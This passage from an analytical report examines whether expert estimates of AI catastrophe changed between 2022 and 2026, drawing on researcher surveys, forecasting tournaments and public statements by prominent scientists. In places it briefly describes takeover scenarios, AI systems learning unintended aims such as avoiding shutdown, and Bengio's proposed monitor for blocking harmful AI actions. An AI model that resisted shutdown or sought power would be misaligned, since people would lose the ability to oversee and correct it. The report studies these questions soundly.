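The long-run question had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. As the first section noted, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell between the two surveys. The share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. By the usual formula for comparing two polls, the margin of error for the change in that share is about 4.5 points. The drop was more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who replied.

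Researchers' mean estimates fell for both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so their views seem to have moved toward the middle of the scale rather than become more optimistic.

There is also a technical reason for caution. In 2022 only 76% of the people who took part answered the long-run question, because many gave up before the end. In 2023 it was 97%. If the people who gave up in 2022 were mostly unworried, the 2022 figures were too high and part of the fall never happened. The size of this effect has a limit. Suppose that all 179 missing respondents would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The 2022 mean would then have been

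$$\frac{559 \times 14\% + 179 \times 0\%}{738} \approx 10.6\%$$

and the share giving at least 10% would have been about 36%. On that extreme assumption, the mean still fell slightly, but the share hardly changed. The real effect was probably much smaller, since people abandon long questionnaires for many reasons. But it leaves the evidence that estimates fell weaker than the evidence that they did not rise.

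The absence of a rise is the more important result. Under the tracking hypothesis, estimates should have risen between the two rounds, because the best-known warnings of 2023 all came in that period. The survey could have picked up even a modest effect on the long-run question. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and that share fell in the next round. If it had risen by a little over two percentage points, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

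Answers to two other questions fit the same pattern. The proportion of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of that increase came before ChatGPT, when the public heard little about extinction from AI, and the two-point rise during the surge in attention is well within the margin of error. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 59% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" in 2022, and 55% did in 2023. A year of warnings from well-known colleagues does not seem to have changed many researchers' views on this question.

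This counts against a strong version of the tracking hypothesis, at least for researchers, but does not rule out a weaker one. In 2023, reading about extinction could have raised researchers' estimates while seeing GPT-4 make elementary mistakes lowered them, leaving little net change. The survey had no question about why respondents' views had changed and did not follow the same people over time, so its results cannot separate these influences.

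### Does 5% mean 5%?

The median was exactly 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which looks suspicious. Perhaps researchers write 5% whenever they want to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". An automated account made this objection in a comment on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a play-money prediction market on the survey's next result. It called 5% "a stubborn Schelling point", meaning an answer people settle on because it seems the natural choice, and noted that the median had not moved despite big advances in AI.

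The objection contains two claims. The first is that researchers who write 5% really believe the chance is far smaller, perhaps one in a million. The second is that 5% is such a convenient answer that the median would stay there even if beliefs changed. The evidence is fairly strong against the first claim and mostly supports the second.

AI Impacts points out that somebody who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Reading 5% as "practically zero" also doesn't explain why many people answered 10% or 50%. If that reading were right, one large group would hold estimates above 10% and another would hold estimates near zero, with almost nobody in between, which would be odd.

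In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to divide their probability among the same five outcomes. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues, so researchers from these conferences do not always give a median of 5% for this outcome. With this result included, the long-run record is less steady than the three AI Impacts rounds suggest. Estimates may have dipped in 2019 and recovered by 2022, though differences between the two teams' surveys could also explain the gap.

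One experiment supports the idea that people report much higher probabilities than they would on reflection. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave extinction risks nearly a million times smaller when they were first shown the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that nobody else appears to have observed an effect of this size, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had not. If 5% were an exaggeration that careful thought corrects, their estimates should be lower. This reply is not decisive, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. But even if the question format inflates every estimate, it should do so in every round, so it would make the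 estimates too high without distorting the trend.

Rounding is a more serious problem for measuring the trend. On the 2023 long-run question, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, 20% gave them at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave them 10% or more. The median respondent was in the middle group, most of whom presumably answered exactly 5%. If 7% of the sample had answered 1% instead of 10%, the median would still have been 5%, even though a noticeable minority of the field would have almost stopped worrying.

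Rounding can also make a small difference look large. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% when the survey asked about AI advances at any time and 10% when it asked about loss of control. The medians differed this much because 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the first question and 51% did on the second, so only the second share was above half. The difference between those shares is within the margin of error, and the means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. Rounding therefore partly explains why researchers seemed to think this outcome more likely from loss of control than from AI in general.

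The repeated 5% does reflect researchers' belief that the risk is well above negligible, but it is a poor measure of change. The mean and the share giving at least 10% are better.

### Forecasts of HLMI did move

Researchers' answers to other questions changed considerably. In 2022 their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. In the 2023 survey, 14 months later, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for the full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, moved from 2164 to 2116.

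These dates are best not taken too literally. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, yet respondents put the two milestones about 70 years apart. Answers also varied with the format of the question. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the probability of HLMI by particular years implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning individual answers into a single forecast requires judgments about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

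The shift to earlier dates is much more certain than the dates themselves. Even the 2023 figure of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who named years and found that a shift that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.0001$).

Researchers reconsidered both when HLMI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. They changed their arrival estimates by more than a decade but gave much the same risk estimates as before, or slightly lower ones. The questionnaire was nearly the same in both years and the respondents came from a similar pool, so careless answers cannot explain why the median risk estimate did not change.

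A much earlier date for HLMI is no reason for alarm to a researcher who thinks faster progress is good, though many people who fear AI would find it more worrying because it leaves less time to learn how to control the technology. Respondents were divided on how fast AI should progress. When the 2023 survey asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

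It is harder to say whether attention itself contributed to the change in dates. ChatGPT and its rivals were both a technical surprise and the main reason for the public excitement, so a researcher could have responded to either. Forecasts for most specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved a good deal less than the overall date. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was only one year. Researchers may have learned something about general progress that did not apply to particular tasks, or a widespread feeling that everything was speeding up may have affected their answers to the broadest question most. In the second case, attention may have affected researchers' expectations about speed without affecting their estimates of danger.

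### The 2024 round

The 2024 round could show whether estimates fell as attention declined, but its results do not appear to have come out. AI Impacts described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. In March 2026 the creator of the Manifold market was still waiting for them before settling the bets, and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still used the 2023 round for its HLMI dates.

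Because of the delay, survey data are missing exactly where the stability hypothesis, which predicts unchanged estimates, differs from the other two. Traders on Manifold gave a 69% chance that the median for extremely bad outcomes would be above 5%, which would not fit any of the three hypotheses very well. However, they had staked only a small amount of play money, and many of the comments came from automated accounts.

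When the results appear, the share of researchers who put the probability at 10% or more will be more informative than the median. The median could stay at 5% after a substantial fall in concern, for the reasons given above, and could jump to 10% if that share rose from 38% to just over half. If about as many people answered as in 2023, a change in the share of more than roughly 2.6 points would exceed the margin of error. A fall to 30% would be good evidence that researchers' concern declined over the same period as attention. A figure near 38% would count against both tracking and reassessment. AI Impacts would have to run the survey again to show whether estimates recovered in 2026.

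### Surveys without a second round

Other surveys of researchers come from the years when attention was low or returning, but each is a single measurement. In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why experts disagree. Their answers fell into two broad outlooks, in which AI is either a tool that people can control or an agent that they may not be able to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

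Field suggests that clearer explanations of the basic concepts would help experts discuss the risk. If unfamiliarity also kept concern low, publicity should raise estimates by introducing more researchers to the arguments. The AI Impacts results from 2022 and 2023 show little sign of this. Perhaps the publicity spread the conclusion that AI could kill everyone without the reasoning behind it, or perhaps researchers learn the vocabulary because they already worry about AI. Surveying people only once cannot establish which came first.

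Field's survey cannot show a trend either, even when compared with an earlier survey. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The 78% in Field's survey agreed with a much weaker claim, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the two surveys drew on different groups of people. The difference between the two figures is therefore not good evidence that concern more than doubled as public attention faded.

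A survey from the second peak in attention is also hard to compare with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, because the two asked about different things. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 survey offered five speeds for AI progress worldwide and asked which would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and only 35% chose slower progress. Researchers may well have become more cautious in those three years, a period in which AI improved enormously. But a researcher who favored a slowdown at the frontier in both years could have been in the minority in 2023 and the majority in 2026.

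## AI safety specialists and prominent scientists

Few machine learning researchers specialize in catastrophic risk. Those who do, and the few famous scientists who warn about it, had the most reason to notice when politicians and journalists lost interest. If attention fell because people reassessed the danger, some of these specialists and scientists should have lowered their estimates in 2024 and 2025 and been able to explain why. Yoshua Bengio partly did. Most of the others whose views were recorded more than once stayed as worried as before or grew more worried. But the record is incomplete, and nobody appears to have asked them the same question before and after attention fell.

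### Surveys of safety specialists

The most recent survey dates from February 2026, seven months before the September surge. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. It published results for the 59 who consented. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered less than 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

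That median is five times the 5% typical of machine learning researchers, but the two figures measure different things. The summit question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. People who were already worried were also overrepresented on the guest list. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, which he thought represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

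Earlier surveys of such people are scarce. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed only two surveys of safety and governance experts. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes one from August 2020, which went to researchers at a dozen organizations and some independent researchers. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, had a larger part in another, held in May 2021. *Existential risk from AI survey results* gives the overall estimates from both.

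| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 published | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

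The median estimate tripled in nine months, but the two surveys differ too much for this to show a trend. MIRI employees, whose average answer in 2021 was 80%, made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer in 2021 and 2% in 2020. They explain only part of the gap, since the 2021 median was still 26% without them and the people who named no employer. The answer format may also have lowered the 2020 estimates. Respondents that year chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal. The 2020 question also counted deliberate misuse of AI, but that should, if anything, have made its answers higher.

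If membership and wording can move the median by 20 points in nine months, the 5-point difference between 2021 and 2026 is almost no evidence of whether people changed their minds. The 2026 result is better evidence that concern had not collapsed among the field's leaders after two years of fading attention, although a person who had stopped believing in the danger would be unlikely to attend.

Specialists do change their minds. In the 2020 survey, 69% said that since entering the field they had lowered their probability for the scenario that first made the subject famous, in which a single hostile AI rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. The organizers cautioned that other scenarios may have come to seem likelier by comparison, so the total risk need not have fallen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential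 catastrophe by 2070, from 5% in Carlsmith (2021) to more than 10% by May 2022. Both changes came before ChatGPT, so the swings in public attention after 2022 cannot have caused them.

### What the setbacks of 2025 changed

In the second half of 2025, people who warned about AI had to explain why progress seemed to be slowing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August after much hype, and many users found it disappointing. Investors worried about a bubble. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said the "Doomer narratives were wrong".

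For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, part of MIT Technology Review's December 2025 series on AI hype, a journalist asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety whether their views had changed. By the journalist's account, most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. As a group, they still thought AI that matches or outperforms people at any task was possible and extremely dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a lot of people should be working on the problem even if such AI were 30 years away.

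Expecting dangerous AI later should lower an estimate of catastrophe in the next ten years, but it might not change an estimate for all time. The interviewees changed their minds about how fast AI would advance, and they cited technical developments as the reason. Rapid progress in 2026 has since removed much of the basis for that change.

Some prominent campaigners became gloomier in the same months. In *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (August 2025), Nate Soares said "We've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thought that in two years humans could lose control of AI, and that companies had no plan to prevent it. Washington was paying little attention to the risk at the time, so their alarm was not following the political mood.

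None of this is a measured trend. The interviews record attitudes and expected dates, but they don't provide probabilities of catastrophe from both before and after attention declined. They also left out anyone who had concluded that the danger was small and moved to other work.

### Hinton, Amodei, LeCun and Hubinger

Geoffrey Hinton's estimates show no decline. Lichtenberg dates Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% to May 2023. In late 2024 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether his view had changed. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied, and when asked whether the odds had risen, he said "If anything." The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported this as a chance of human extinction within 30 years, up from an earlier estimate of 10%. Depending on which account of his earlier view is right, his estimate was either unchanged or somewhat higher by the end of 2024, a year in which attention fell.

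*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Hinton as putting the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", also in 2024. He may have been giving his own view there, and allowing for colleagues who disagree when he said 10% to 20%. A reader who compared the higher figure from one interview with the lower figure from the next would wrongly conclude that his estimate had fallen sharply. By December 2025 Hinton was promoting a possible remedy, telling Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that people might stay safe if AI cared for them as a mother does for her child, but this doesn't show that he thought the danger had shrunk.

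Public estimates by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show no decline either. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, a website of dated quotations, quotes him as saying in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation" might be between 10% and 25%. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, which matches the top of his earlier range but describes a vaguer outcome.

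Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, has been equally steady. He wrote in October 2023 that AI was considerably less likely to cause human extinction than most other potential causes, because people have a say in how they build it. In November 2024 he predicted that superhuman AI would arrive, remain under human control, and "not dominate us nor kill us". The two sides don't seem to have moved closer as attention declined.

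In September 2026, during the second peak in attention, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He was backing the former colleague whose resignation post had just spread widely. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning a way to make such a system reliably do what people want. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) reports that he considered current risks low, so nearly all of his estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet. Without an earlier figure from him, we cannot tell whether he had become more worried.

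### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio is the clearest case of a prominent scientist becoming more hopeful. In July 2023 he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. *P(Doom)*, a prediction market on his next public estimate, quotes an account of how he reached that figure. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or humans using it, would then turn against humanity. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so other considerations must have lowered his estimate a little.

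Yoshua Bengio was still warning about extinction in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that even a 1% chance of it was unacceptable. Three months later he said his optimism had grown "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He said he had felt "desperate" in 2023 because he had no idea how to solve the problem, but was now confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

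Bengio proposes training a model, which he calls Scientist AI, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Today's chatbots learn to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and he thinks both steps can teach them aims that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. Scientist AI's training data would separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs, from records of what people said, and the model would have to explain why they said it. If many people claimed that the Earth was flat, it should infer that they were mistaken. Because the model would have no stake in the outcome, it could judge whether another AI's planned action was likely to cause harm, and a safeguard could then block the action.

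In April 2026 Bengio attributed his growing confidence mainly to about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which such a system would almost never do harm of its own accord (Wiblin (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). He lowered his estimate of one danger and gave a reason that others can check, as the reassessment hypothesis predicts. The change came while attention was low, so comparing dates alone would wrongly count it as support for tracking.

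There are reasons to discount Bengio's optimism. He founded LawZero, the nonprofit developing the idea, and LawZero needs far more money than the roughly $35 million it has raised. He acknowledges that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his view, and critics doubt that the method would be ready in time. He has accused AI companies of "motivated cognition", or avoiding thoughts that threaten their self-image, and he is open to the same suspicion when he judges his own method.

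It isn't clear that his overall estimate fell, either. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was now probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he could see a way to avoid losing control. His 2023 estimate of 20% already included humans using the technology against humanity, so his total could have stayed about the same even if he thought loss of control had become less likely. Companies also may not build a safe system even if someone knows how.

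### Pressures on public estimates

Lists of famous people's estimates make changes look easier to track than they are. PauseAI, a campaign group that publishes one, warns that people define the outcome differently and often leave out the deadline. The website that quotes Amodei lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as thinking extinction "very unlikely", though its only evidence is that he signed the 2023 statement calling extinction risk a global priority. Some estimates are too wide to show change. In August 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, accepted a range of 10% to 90%, and almost any later estimate of his would fall within it.

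Publicly stated estimates are also partly advocacy. If somebody who has spent years calling for regulation announced that the danger was half what he had thought, opponents would quote him, allies might feel betrayed, and his organization could lose donors. A sceptic who has called the fear absurd would face similar embarrassment if he announced that the danger was greater than he had thought. Some people may therefore have changed their minds in 2024 or 2025 without saying so, and the lack of public retractions is only modest evidence that views stayed the same.

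Specialists also face pressure to give low estimates. In the discussion of the 2021 survey, one specialist admitted that he had given unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI when he expected high ones to put his listeners off. The survey's organizer at MIRI argued that a low number makes a speaker sound like a sober scientist and a high one like a doomsday prophet. Jacob Coxon said in September 2026 that AI executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and expressed more fear in private.

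If he is right, public estimates could rise when expressing alarm becomes respectable, even if private beliefs stay the same. Anonymous surveys should also produce higher estimates than public statements, but the evidence for that is mixed. The 2021 survey's estimates were higher than most published ones, but three earlier anonymous surveys did not produce such high figures.

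## Recruited panels of experts and superforecasters

Participants in forecasting studies don't have to defend their numbers in the press and can earn money for accuracy, which removes some of the pressures on public estimates. Two large studies by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected its last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about a catastrophe of the same size in May and June 2026. Attention peaked, faded and partly recovered between the two studies.

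The experts' estimates for 2100 look lower in the second study, but the two studies had different participants and different ways of questioning them, so the lower figures are much weaker evidence of a decline than they seem.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Of the 169 people who took part, a little over half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

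The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the full report quoted in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists. The quoted dropout rates were 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. One commenter also suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers were unusually open to odd ideas.

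Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers then put them in online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The hope is that people who can predict a careful group's answers also judge the question itself well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that this skill goes with accuracy on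 short-range questions, but it is unclear whether it does on long-range ones. The organizers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

### Experts and superforecasters were far apart

These were the median estimates at the end of the tournament, with the number of respondents in brackets. The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
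|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 10% catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalled the estimates for extinction from AI as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause. Anyone who took his 6% as the baseline and later found the experts' actual median of 3% for AI would wrongly conclude that the estimate had halved.

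The experts' 12% is based on only 30 people, and the five who were best at predicting other participants' answers had a median of 3%. Hadshar reports that high scorers in both groups tended to give lower estimates. Better forecasters may worry less, but the pattern may also mean very little, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social circle whose members had spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

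In the teams' written arguments, sceptics doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. They also thought killing almost everyone would be logistically very hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go after them. Others answered that an AI could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, might improve itself until it found other means, and would need to succeed only once.

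A survey after the tournament may not show how much the first of these doubts mattered, because the wording of its question could explain the whole increase it found. When asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, superforecasters who had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% gave a median of 1%, and AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Hadshar presents this as a large increase, but the follow-up question asked for the probability of "human extinction" and, as quoted, did not say that AI had to be the cause. With no assumption about AGI, the median for extinction from any cause had also been 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts across all fields.

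### Four months of argument changed few minds

The tournament was partly a test of persuasion, but few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money on offer. The published version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. It argues that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed each piece of evidence impartially, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future, which nobody could soon prove wrong, but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

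Some participants blamed the format for how little views converged. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecast, and said his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. A better format might have helped, though probably not much. In a later project, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people from opposite camps worked through the disagreement together and also converged very little.

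This is some evidence against the tracking hypothesis. If paid opponents could not shift someone's estimate over four months of debate, a year of headlines probably would not shift it much either. The comparison is imperfect because the tournament exposed people to arguments from both sides, which could have cancelled out, while the best-known warnings of 2023 all pushed in one direction. The result is no better for the reassessment hypothesis, because people who resist good arguments for worrying more may also resist good arguments for worrying less.

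### What the forecasters got wrong

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

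The two groups were about equally accurate once questions on climate technology, weapons and other subjects were included, so the full results don't support trusting the experts' 12% over the superforecasters' 2%. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so accuracy about benchmarks in 2024 is, so far, little evidence of who is right about 2100.

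The errors gave sceptics a reason to raise their estimates. Someone who put the risk low because powerful AI seemed far away had learned by mid-2025 that it was arriving faster than expected. This evidence came when political attention was near its lowest. It is unknown whether the tournament's sceptics did raise their estimates, because participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022.

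### A panel that answers every month

The second study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, was designed to detect such changes. It has surveyed its members roughly once a month since summer 2025, starting with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The public group, which is weighted to resemble the country, consists mostly of unusually engaged participants from earlier research.

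Asking the same people again should help separate real changes of opinion from noise, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out. There is a lot of noise. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

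The eighth survey (Wave 8) ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question. That question was about how much AI would matter by 2040, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does not compare old and new dates for AGI, despite its title. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), and the rise of humans at level 10.

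| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures cover the 264 people who answered both times. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

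If the tracking hypothesis were right, the public's answers should have changed the most. They barely changed, and the largest change came from the superforecasters, who had been the most surprised by AI's progress in the earlier tournament. The superforecasters seem to have been learning from evidence more than following the news. However, the scale measures importance, not danger. Most of these experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, so a higher level does not necessarily mean more fear.

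Wave 8 also included questions about AGI, defined as affordable AI that beats 90% of human professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Superforecasters were more doubtful than experts about fast progress in the 2022 tournament, but that gap seems to have closed.

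### The 2026 estimates of catastrophe

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe directly. As described in the first section, the median expert put the probability of AI causing a 10% catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

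The written arguments summarized by the Forecasting Research Institute may explain why the scenarios differ so much. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% if progress is rapid, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the typical expert attributed roughly 30% of the risk to AI.

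The institute's summary does not give superforecaster or public medians for AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed. It does give all three groups' medians for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put this at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than experts, the reverse of their positions on AI catastrophe in 2022. But 50 deaths and 800 million deaths are too different for these answers to show what superforecasters now think about AI catastrophe.

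### Has the experts' estimate fallen from 12%?

The 2022 question did not specify how fast AI would progress, so a comparison needs a single figure for 2026. One way to get it is to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. The panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, offers tempting weights of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If $m$ is the probability of catastrophe in the moderate scenario, the overall probability by 2100 is

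$$0.28 \times 2\% + 0.49 \times m + 0.23 \times 10\% = 2.86\% + 0.49\,m$$

The moderate figure should lie between the other two. With $m$ at 2%, the total is 3.8%, and with $m$ at 10%, it is 7.8%. The same calculation works for the earlier deadlines.

| 10% catastrophe caused by AI | AI experts' median, 2022 | Blend of experts' medians, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
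| By 2100 | 12% | 3.8% to 7.8% |

The blend has serious problems, but taken at face value, the estimate for the whole century has fallen by a third to two thirds. The estimate for 2030 has hardly fallen and may have doubled, even though the time left before that deadline shrank from about eight years to four and a half. This pattern might be real, in which case experts have become more worried about the next few years and less worried about the long run.

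#### The weights are not probabilities

The worst problem is that the 28% and 23% are predictions of how the panel would vote. The survey described the three scenarios to the panel, known as LEAP, and asked members to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow. The institute published the results in November 2025 and reported these figures as the chances that each scenario would happen.

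Critics soon objected that a predicted share of a vote is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 80% sure that she will win. Similarly, one panelist could answer 23% because he is certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. He gives unmistakably rapid progress no chance. Another could answer 23% because she thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. She could just as reasonably answer 0%, the vote share she thinks most likely.

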